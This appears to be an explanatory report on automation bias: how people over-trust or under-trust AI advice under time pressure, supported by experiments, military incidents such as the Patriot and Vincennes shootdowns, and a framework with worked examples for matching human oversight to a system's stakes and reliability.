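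The alerts could still be worth having. If both kinds of error count equally and the students' behaviour stayed the same, alerts would reduce total errors as long as they were wrong for fewer than about one patient in three. Students who saw fewer wrong alerts might trust them more, which would lower that threshold. A high rate of over-reliance doesn't by itself show that people would do better without the system, because the system's benefits may outweigh the harm.

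The students made about as many errors with wrong alerts when a patient had eight medicines as when a patient had three, and interruptions made no significant difference either. This doesn't fit well with the effort-saving explanation, which predicts more mistakes when checking takes more work. But looking up the one medicine named in an alert may have taken about as long with eight medicines as with three.

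Training in AI does not remove over-trust. The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

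Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases. Those given faulty recommendations scored 73.3% and put it first in 76.1%. The faulty set had errors in only three of the six cases, so those three presumably account for most of the difference. If they account for all of it, the faulty advice reduced correct first choices in those cases by about 29 percentage points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so it matters little that the model, GPT-4o, is now old.

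The trial measures the harm from faulty advice but not how often the physicians accepted it. In the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, Akhtar (2025) treats a larger gap between the groups' scores as stronger automation bias. Because every physician had access to ChatGPT, the trial also can't show whether those given faulty advice did worse than they would have alone.

### Identifying aircraft

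*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People who knew the least about AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with some background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which a little knowledge makes people trust AI before they understand its limits. The explanation is plausible, but switching isn't always an error, since a person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The top of the scale also represents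 very few people, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the study's quiz questions about AI correctly.

A supplementary analysis comes closer to measuring good judgement. It includes only switches from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of these switches that were improvements rose with their AI background, from about half to nearly 70%.

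Kahn and colleagues used the same test to compare cadets with the public, and their results show how much the choice of denominator matters. The cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. But the AI was right in about half of the trials, so those trials had no wrong advice to follow. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, gives 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

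Even these figures don't count people who made the same mistake as the AI from the start and kept their answer. The denominator still includes those people, although they had no correct answer for wrong advice to overturn. In practice, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If each group was as accurate in the real test as in practice, wrong advice overturned roughly 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's.

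The study also reports that both groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These figures probably don't measure under-reliance, because only about half the trials had right advice, and the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine-tenths of it. The study counted advice as followed only if a person switched to it, so people who started with the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed seem to have been counted as rejecting the advice.

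The cadets' advantage may not come from their military training, because they also knew more about AI, were more likely to be studying science or engineering, and took the test in 2025, three years after the public. They did pay more attention to evidence about the adviser: they switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" and 4.6% when it was still being tested. The public switched about equally often in both cases.

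### Simulated decisions to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much more switching. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with each image marked as showing enemies or civilian allies. One image then returned without its mark, and participants could take as long as they liked to decide which mark it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

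| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Some of these reversals corrected a mistake, so the reversal rates don't measure over-reliance alone. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of harm. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and the instructions had included a reminder that errors could kill children. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed in a text box.

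Participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and it makes sense for someone unsure of their memory to defer to a partner who probably saw better. Their mistake was to believe that the robot was such a partner. In the second experiment they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and those who thought it more capable than themselves were more likely to change their answers. They couldn't have learned to trust it by seeing it succeed, because nobody told them which answers were right. They seem to have assumed from the beginning that the robot was good at the task.

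This is the clearest case of over-trust among these experiments, because the participants acted on a false belief. It doesn't show how soldiers would treat a real targeting system, because the participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble military procedures.

### Do people trust machines more than other people?

If people have a special faith in machines, they should follow an AI's advice more readily than the same advice from a person. In the face experiment, people agreed with 17.9 wrong predictions from the supposed AI and 16.7 from the supposed human, which was not a significant difference. The West Point cadets also treated the two about equally. In Horowitz and Kahn's larger sample, people switched their answers more often after advice from a well-tested human than from a well-tested AI, but more often after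 advice from an AI still in testing than from a human still in training.

In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, participants in a game saw another player's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate with that player. Of those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did so when an AI recommended it. The same recommendation from a human expert had no significant effect.

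These results don't support a general rule that people trust machines more. They fit better with the idea that people trust whichever adviser they think suits the task, but that idea doesn't obviously explain why participants preferred an AI's judgement of another player's intentions.

### Novices and experts

We might expect experts to resist wrong advice because they can compare it with their own better judgement. Horowitz and Kahn's results fit this on a small scale. People who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% of those who got none right. In a 2023 study of mammogram reading by Jovchevski and colleagues, wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, but the less experienced were more likely to follow it.

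Pilots showed the opposite pattern in a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. The two findings may be compatible. A radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion can use their skill to reject it, but a pilot who gets no alert will notice a problem only if they are already checking the instruments. Years of flying with reliable automation may improve a pilot's judgement while weakening the habit of checking. Neither study tested this explanation.

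Experts can over-trust AI advice too. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, which also varied the time available, 28 trained pathology experts made 560 estimates of the share of tumour cells with help from an AI. They abandoned their own estimate for the AI's in 67 cases. This improved the result 29 times and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues give the rate of automation bias as 7%, which is 38 of the 560 estimates. The overturn rate must be higher, because many of those estimates did not involve a correct first judgement followed by wrong advice.

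Confidence in their own expertise can also lead people to trust an AI too little. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, cites evidence that people who consider themselves experts may reject an AI's advice because they overrate their own ability. A hospital that tested only its trainees for over-reliance could therefore miss both over-reliance and under-reliance among its senior doctors.

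## What time pressure does to over-trust

People who are short of time usually rely more on an AI system's advice, but not always too much. Suppose a fraud analyst judges 90% of payments correctly with five minutes for each and 70% with 20 seconds, while the bank's model is right 80% of the time. If the analyst's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the analyst will be right in 69% of their disagreements with five minutes per payment, but in only 37% with 20 seconds. The analyst should therefore defer to the model more often when hurried, and will accept more of its mistakes as a result, even with an accurate view of its reliability.

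An experiment can therefore show that time pressure increases reliance, and even over-reliance, without showing that it increases over-trust. To find out whether hurried people rely on a system too much, researchers have to compare its accuracy with theirs when they work alone, and check whether they can still tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

In an early experiment, Rice, Keller and colleagues asked people to find targets in a simulated drone mission with help from an automated aid (*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, 2009). People in a hurry depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes a related finding by Rice and Keller. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than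 it would have done alone, while hurried people matched or beat it. In the 2013 paper's own experiment, hurrying helped less when the target was easy to find, presumably because people could find it without the aid.

Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might stop people from relying too little on good systems. This is risky because it works only while the system stays as reliable as it was in testing. If a bank rushes its analysts into agreeing with a model, it gets roughly the accuracy it could get from the model without paying analysts.

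### When following the machine more would raise accuracy

Passport officers reportedly have a target of 40 to 70 seconds per traveller. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested 129 members of the public, who saw pairs of photographs for only two, five or ten seconds and judged whether both showed the same person. Participants gave a first answer, saw the result from a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They had unlimited time to answer but could not look at the photographs again. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

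Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after two seconds of viewing, 17.0% after five and 14.8% after ten. With less time to look, they made more mistakes in their first answers, so the system contradicted them more often and they had more chances to switch. The higher rates therefore don't necessarily mean that participants were more willing to follow the system when hurried.

The system was wrong about only two pairs at each viewing time. Its wrong verdicts reduced participants' accuracy on those pairs by 44% at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten, relative to their first answers. The larger drops at two and five seconds suggest more over-reliance under time pressure, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few machine errors, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

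Participants were right 78.9% of the time with the system's help, compared with 65.3% for their first answers. They would have scored 92.3% by accepting every verdict, so on average they relied on the system too little. Over the 78 pairs, the system alone made six mistakes, while the average participant finished with about 16. The published counts imply that participants on average corrected between one and two of the system's mistakes but got about 12 pairs wrong that it had right. The review would be justified only if each correction mattered as much as seven or eight of the added mistakes.

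But if participants had accepted every verdict, their catch rate would have been zero. A border agency that keeps officers as a check on the system needs them to follow it when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. Participants could barely do this. By the same rough calculation, they gave way about half the time when the system correctly contradicted them and about 40% of the time when it was wrong to. Making them rely on the system more or less would not have solved that problem.

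### When the advice comes first

The clearest rise in over-reliance comes from an experiment in which people saw the advice before they had formed a view. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to use a set of logical rules to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers counted it as over-reliance when a participant gave an AI answer that was not the best. To create time pressure, they showed a clock that counted down 60 seconds for each alien and then turned red, though participants could continue after that.

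In the first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, alternately with and without a clock. Those who saw the recommendation together with the puzzle over-relied on it 51% of the time without the clock and 56% with it, but the difference was not significant. However, people who had worked against the clock kept up their faster pace after it disappeared, so the blocks without it were not a reliable comparison.

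In the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues assigned 316 people to work for a full 20 minutes either with or without time pressure. Time pressure significantly raised over-reliance, from 41% to 59%, among those who saw the recommendation first. Among those who had to answer before seeing it, the rate rose from 36% to 44%, an increase the researchers describe as marginal.

It is less clear that the hurried participants relied on the AI too much. Those who saw the recommendation first scored 0.77 out of 1 per puzzle without time pressure and 0.74 with it, but their average time fell from 76 seconds to 41. At those speeds, a person would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes instead of 16. Scores for people with no AI fell further under time pressure, from 0.66 to 0.51, so the advice raised scores about twice as much when people were hurried. A clinic with a long queue and minor complaints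 might accept slightly lower scores in exchange for the speed, but this would be much harder to accept if one wrong prescription could kill a patient.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's choice of uncrewed vehicle for a mission. People used the advice less accurately with 12 seconds. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in Tatasciore and Loft's study also detected fewer of the aid's errors with the shorter limit. Tatasciore and Loft found that showing people more about how the aid worked improved accuracy overall but did not prevent the decline under time pressure.

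### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

The experiment in which pathology experts estimated shares of tumour cells also tested time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had the experts assess 20 images alone, then again two weeks later with the AI's estimates. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

Time pressure increased the experts' reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54 on a version of the weight-of-advice scale, where 1 means adopting the AI's estimate completely. The increase was modest but statistically significant. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, by about 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale from under five years in the field to over 15. Each step therefore lowered reliance by about as much as time pressure raised it.

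Despite the extra reliance, wrong advice replaced a correct estimate as often under time pressure as without it, in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each group. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent.

Both halves of that conclusion are uncertain. Equal counts in groups of 280 could hide a real increase of about four percentage points. The errors also varied so much within each group of 19 that the gap between the averages could easily be due to chance. Experts sometimes change an estimate when they see the same image again, even without advice, so some of the 38 changes after the two-week interval may have had nothing to do with the AI.

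*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a similar rise in reliance among pathologists, from 0.49 to 0.55. It appears to use the same 560 estimates, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

The AI still helped on average. It reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. Experts with ten seconds and the AI did slightly better than experts with unlimited time and no AI, even though the AI made substantial errors on about half the images.

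### When people have already made up their minds

Time pressure can also make people rely on an AI less. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long people had to examine a case before giving a first answer and how long they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, less time to examine the case did not consistently increase reliance, while less time to reconsider usually reduced it. Cao and colleagues also found that people generally kept their first answers. Someone who already has an answer needs time to weigh a suggestion that contradicts it, and without that time, the easiest choice is to keep the first answer.

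Hurrying may also make people worse at judging advice, without making them consistently more or less likely to follow it. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people get right only about 55% of the time. Participants answered, saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time, and answered again. Some saw only the verdict, some also saw the words that had influenced it, and some saw an explanation written by ChatGPT, which could plausibly justify either verdict.

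Each participant worked under three payment schemes. All three offered a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer, but one also deducted 80 cents for a wrong answer, and another paid the bonus only for answers given within 30 seconds. With the time limit, participants who saw ChatGPT's explanations abandoned more of their correct answers after wrong advice and corrected fewer of their wrong answers after right advice.

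People may have become worse at judging when to follow the AI, which would fit both changes better than Haduong and Smith's explanation that people relied on it more. Heavier reliance would explain the lost correct answers, but it would also have led people to correct more of their own mistakes, and they corrected fewer. The evidence for the lost correct answers is firmer, since a statistical model covering all the conditions found no clear effect on corrections.

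Participants took an average of 30 seconds per review when they had no limit, but only 20 when they had a limit of 30, so a visible countdown can make people hurry more than the deadline requires. Participants who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed, probably because they didn't know what a fake review looks like.

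### Why the experiments disagree

The main experiments differ in what the deadline limited, when people saw the advice and how often it was right.

| Experiment | What the deadline limited | When people saw the advice | How often it was right | Response to wrong advice under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | The whole puzzle, though nobody enforced the limit | With the puzzle, or after a first answer | Best answer about 60% of the time | Over-reliance rose from 41% to 59% with advice first, and from 36% to 44% with advice second |
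| Hua and colleagues | Looking, but not answering | After a first answer | 92.3% | No significant change, with two machine errors per condition |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Looking and answering | With the image, two weeks after an unaided estimate | Highly accurate for about half the images | 19 correct estimates overturned with pressure and 19 without |
| Haduong and Smith | The whole decision, as a condition of the bonus | After a first answer | 50% | More correct answers abandoned, especially with ChatGPT's explanations |

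Much of the disagreement makes sense if people in a hurry stay close to wherever they started. Swaroop and colleagues explain their result this way. People tend to start from the first piece of information they get and adjust away from it, which psychologists call "anchoring", and under time pressure they may stop adjusting sooner. If they see the AI's advice first, they end up close to it. This would also explain why Cao's participants, who started from their own answers, relied on the AI less when they had little time to reconsider.

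In luggage-screening experiments published in 2022, Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or nine seconds to inspect each X-ray. When an automated aid gave its advice before the inspection, the shorter time harmed performance with or without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter time harmed only the people working without it. The shorter time never improved the combined performance of person and aid, which was mostly worse than that of the aid alone. Combined performance can fall because people rely on an aid too little or too much, and later researchers have cited this work in support of opposite conclusions. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely on automation less in a hurry, and Salatino and colleagues cite it in support of over-reliance.

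People also need some confidence in their first answer to stick with it when the system disagrees. In the face-matching experiment, participants who called their first answer a guess switched to the system's wrong verdict in 33% of trials, compared with 15% for those who said "probably" and 7% for those who said "definitely". Participants judging hotel reviews were close to guessing, so it isn't surprising that they gave up correct answers even after answering first.

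This suggests that a deadline can make people rely on the system more or less, depending on which part of the work it shortens. People with less time to look at a case are less sure of their own view and defer to the system more easily, while those with less time to reconsider may not take in its advice at all. This is only an inference from experiments that differ in many other ways, but an auditor can ask whether reviewers lose time before or after they see the system's output.

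A change in over-reliance is also harder to detect when the machine makes few errors. Swaroop's participants met an imperfect recommendation in about four puzzles out of ten, so a change in how they handled such recommendations was fairly easy to detect. Hua's participants met two wrong verdicts in each block of 26 pairs. Error rates in real use are often closer to Hua's, and an experiment that imitates them needs far more trials to detect the same change. A finding of "no significant increase" in over-reliance on a very accurate system is therefore weak evidence that over-reliance did not increase.

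### Deadlines of an hour, and no deadline at all

Time pressure can also change how much of a longer task people hand to an AI. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, asked 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. The researchers used screen and keyboard recordings to estimate the share of working steps that AI had saved each developer, compared with doing the job by hand. The share averaged 45% with one hour and 31% with four. The developers with less time reused more AI output directly and went back to the tool less often to refine it.

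The experiment is weaker evidence about time pressure than it looks. Padmakumar and colleagues varied the deadline to test their new measure, because earlier research had led them to expect more reliance under pressure. If the measure had shown no difference, they would have had reason to doubt the measure rather than the expectation. The groups did not differ significantly on two older kinds of measure, the fraction of AI-written code that developers kept and the mental effort they reported.

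The study is more useful for distinguishing heavy reliance from excessive reliance. Developers who handed more of the work to AI generally understood the finished code less well, as measured by ten questions about how it worked. But some who handed over a moderate or large share, and used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task, still understood the code well. An employer who looked only at the share of work done by AI would have confused them with developers who couldn't explain their own code.

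People may over-rely on an AI even without time pressure. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions. Those given a chatbot could choose whether to use it, and hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

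Shaw and Nave added time pressure in the second experiment, expecting people to rely on the chatbot more. Pressure changed how well people did on their own, but a correct chatbot still made up for some of the harm done by hurrying, and a faulty one reduced accuracy with or without pressure. This is good evidence that over-reliance persists under time pressure, but not that time pressure makes it worse. The result also fits the behaviour of Anthropic's paid testers, who approved most dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Removing a deadline may therefore leave much of the over-reliance in place.

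### Four seconds to decide on an attack

Few experiments on time pressure use military personnel. Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to act as drone operators. Participants had either 15 or four seconds to decide whether to attack, sometimes with an AI's recommendation. They attacked in 96% of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it clearly wasn't, and 60% of those that posed a moral dilemma. Scenario type is the only influence on the attack rate that the researchers report.

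Participants felt less responsible under time pressure. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with four. The AI lowered the rating more, from 75.2 without it to 69.1 with it. Salatino and colleagues suggest that the drop under time pressure supports the idea that such pressure leads to over-reliance. But a person can feel slightly less responsible and still make the same decision. To measure over-reliance, the researchers would have had to compare decisions after right and wrong recommendations.

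Laboratory tasks also lack the fear and confusion of combat. Official inquiries into real incidents can describe decisions made under those conditions, but they can't show what the same crew would have done with more time.

### The Patriot crews who trusted a wrong classification

Patriot is a ground-based system that uses radar and missiles to shoot down aircraft and incoming missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

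The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew therefore believed a missile was heading for them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

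Over-trust played a part, and the crew had learned it in their army training. The board found that this training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, made a similar criticism of Patriot operations in a 2005 report. Patriot ran largely automatically, and operators learned to trust its software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but not the conditions over Iraq, where many friendly aircraft were flying.

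The inquiries found other causes too. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The system's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might have used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so other units could not give the crew a wider picture of air traffic.

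The crew therefore had little evidence against the classification and few ways to get more. A more sceptical operator might have held fire and saved the Tornado, but would have taken a serious risk if the missile had been real. A working radio link and narrower classification criteria would have made the decision easier without requiring anyone to doubt the system on instinct.

### The *Vincennes* crew, who misread correct data

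The USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to the US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the ship's Aegis combat system collected data that the crew had to interpret. Its recordings show that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Yet some of the crew reported that it was descending and speeding up, and an operator associated it with a military code that probably came from a different aircraft. Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected the system's correct identification, which is a simpler account than the inquiry's.

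The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of a possible air threat, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The inquiry concluded that stress and fixation on the task may have played a major part. After the report of a military code, crew members seem to have unconsciously distorted later information to fit the attack they expected. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment". The display design did not help, because the large screens in front of the captain did not show the aircraft's altitude.

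Over-trust in Aegis explains little of this. The crew gave one mistaken reading more weight than the correct data that contradicted it. They needed to notice that the misleading code and the correct altitude conflicted. Better-calibrated trust in the system as a whole might not have helped, since both reached them through its equipment.

The two incidents fit the idea that people in a hurry stay close to their starting assumption. The Patriot crew started from a computer's classification, and the *Vincennes* crew from a colleague's report that the aircraft was a fighter. A rule to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but it could have made the *Vincennes* crew even more likely to dismiss the altitude readings. The captain of the USS *Sides*, a nearby frigate outside the gunfight, tracked the same airliner and judged it was not a threat.

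## How to choose the kind of human control for the stakes and the system's maturity

The right kind of human control for a system depends on five things: how much harm an error does and whether it can be undone, how long a person has to intervene, how many decisions there are, what share of errors reviewers catch, and how reliable the system has been in the conditions where it will work. An organisation that hasn't measured one of these should assume it is unfavourable. For example, a bank that has never tested its analysts shouldn't assume they catch most of its fraud model's mistakes.

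The organisation can then work through these steps:

1. Decide how many uncaught errors would be acceptable. A shop might tolerate 50 wrong refunds a month, while a hospital might tolerate one dangerous prescription in 100,000.
2. Check whether the system, left alone, makes fewer errors than that. If so, it can usually run within limits that match the tested conditions, and people can check samples afterwards.
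3. If it makes too many errors, check whether reviewers could bring the number down by approving each action. They need enough time for each decision, enough colleagues to share the work, and a high enough catch rate.
4. If there is no time for approval, check whether a supervisor could stop or undo an action before it does most of its harm.
5. If neither kind of review works, slow the process or narrow the limits until one of the earlier steps gives an acceptable answer.
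6. If nothing useful remains, do not use the system.

Steps 3 and 4 use the same sum, in which an error that the supervisor notices too late counts as one they didn't catch:

*errors left = actions × error rate × (1 − catch rate)*

The table gives the usual result for each combination. "Grave" harm is serious or impossible to undo. Reviewers count as able to check or stop an action only if tests show that they do it reliably. A team that catches 13.6% of errors therefore belongs in the "neither" rows, even if it was assigned to check or stop actions.

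| Harm from an error, and when people can prevent it | Strong evidence of reliability | Weak evidence of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor; people can check before the action | Human-initiated control, with later checks on samples | In the loop until the evidence improves |
| Minor; people can undo the action soon afterwards | Human-initiated control, with later checks on samples | On the loop |
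| Minor; people can do neither | Human-initiated control | Human-initiated control, with limits that cap the total harm |
| Grave; people can check before the action | In the loop, at least for unusual cases | In the loop, with few enough decisions to examine each one properly |
| Grave; people can stop the action before the harm is complete | On the loop, within the tested conditions | Do not use, unless the process can wait for approval |
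| Grave; people can do neither | Human-initiated control, strictly within the tested conditions | Do not use |

When errors are minor and the system is reliable, the work of reviewing every action outweighs the harm it prevents. Review is worth more with a new system, because each checked decision also adds to the evidence of how reliable the system is. Supervision suits cases where waiting for approval would also do harm. For example, a bank that blocks a stolen card at once stops the thief, and an analyst can lift a mistaken block an hour later.

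When errors could be grave and there is time for review, a person should approve the system's decisions even if it has a good record, because that record may not include the unusual case. If there is no time, only earlier testing can justify using the system, as decades of research did for the F-16's collision-avoidance system. A weapon that selects people as targets should not run in a city where nobody has tested it, because people don't have time to review its choices properly and there is no test evidence to justify relying on it. Its developers can still run the software in the background, where its choices have no effect, and compare them with the choices people make.

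Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, came to a similar view after interviewing 18 senior practitioners in fields such as defence, banking and aviation. They propose that the authority an organisation gives an AI should match its ability to support that authority, for example through testing, containment and tracing what the AI did. They say that giving an AI too much authority is dangerous, and that giving it too little causes needless friction. Although they leave this hypothesis for others to test, it is a useful corrective to maturity models, which usually present more autonomy as progress. Two of the researchers, Bosch and Olsson, published a five-level model of that kind in 2025.

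### A worked example with 10,000 refunds

The figures in this example are illustrative. An online shop's AI system proposes 10,000 refunds, of which 100 are wrong. Each correct refund the system handles saves £1 of staff time. Reviewers cost £20 an hour and spend ten seconds on each refund, which comes to about 28 hours, or £556. They never reject a correct refund. A supervisor who watches the refunds go out costs the same, notices half the errors in time, and catches 60% of those.

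The shop could also let the system make 2,000 of the refunds without review and have staff handle the other 8,000 by hand. If the shop picks the 2,000 at random, about 20 will be wrong. If it picks returns that the warehouse has already scanned in, perhaps only two will be wrong.

The last three columns show what the shop gains or loses overall if a wrong refund costs it £5, £150 or £500.

| Arrangement | Errors left | £5 per error | £150 per error | £500 per error |
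|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | **£9,400** | −£5,100 | −£40,100 |
| Approval, 60% catch rate | 40 | £9,144 | **£3,344** | −£10,656 |
| Approval, 13.6% catch rate | 86 | £8,912 | −£3,616 | −£33,856 |
| Supervision | 70 | £8,994 | −£1,156 | −£25,656 |
| Limit of 2,000, picked at random | 20 | £1,880 | −£1,020 | −£8,020 |
| Limit of 2,000, picked for safety | 2 | £1,988 | £1,698 | **£998** |

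The random limit leaves fewer errors than any form of review, but only because it stops four-fifths of the work, and 1% of the refunds it allows are still wrong. It doesn't come first in any column. If the average unreviewed refund is worth making, the shop should make all 10,000, and if it isn't, making 2,000 of them still loses money. A random limit makes sense mainly in a trial, when the shop doesn't yet know the error rate and wants to cap its losses. A limit that selects the cases the system handles well can be best when errors are expensive.

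The ranking of these controls also changes with the share of errors that reviewers catch. Approval leaves fewer errors than the random limit only if reviewers catch more than 80% of them. If they catch less than 30%, approval leaves more errors than supervision, because the supervisor stops 30% of all errors. A supervisor who noticed every error in time would do as well as the better reviewers, so giving the supervisor longer to reverse a refund could help as much as adding an approval step.

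The choice of control also depends on volume. If all 10,000 refunds arrive within an hour, the shop needs 28 reviewers even if no queue forms. Three reviewers could spend only about one second on each refund, which is too little to expect a 60% catch rate.

The shop can also combine arrangements. Suppose it lets the 2,000 scanned returns go through without review and sends the other 8,000 refunds to reviewers. At a 60% catch rate, 41 errors remain, about as many as when people review everything, and reviewing takes nearly six hours less. If the reviewers spent those hours on closer checks and caught 65% of the errors, 36 would remain.

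Few people would put a price on an error that kills someone. For such errors, an organisation can skip the money columns and compare the number of remaining errors with the limit it set in step 1.

### When adding a person makes the result worse

The example makes human review look better than it is, because it assumes that reviewers never reject a correct refund. In the face-matching experiment, people who could overrule a highly accurate system made far more mistakes than the system did alone.

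Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for such losses in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI when the AI outperformed people. Losses were typical of tasks in which people chose between options, as a reviewer does. Tasks in which people created something, such as a text, looked more promising, though far fewer experiments covered them.

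An organisation should therefore compare the system's results with and without human review. If the system is better than its reviewers at ordinary cases, asking them to judge every case will probably lower accuracy. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved a lot since, so this situation is probably more common now. But an average counts all errors equally. A reviewer who adds ten trivial mistakes and stops one fatal one may be well worth having, and the meta-analysis can't show how often that happens.

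### Loosening control in stages

An organisation with a new system can begin by approving every action and relax that control as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with AI prescriptions. In October 2026, the New York company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system diagnoses acne and issues new prescriptions. An adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

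The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the system may prescribe only low-risk medicines that patients put on their skin. Under rules the office calls "hard stops", the system must block or pass to a doctor anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's timetable for the three stages.

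| Stage | Patients | What doctors do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

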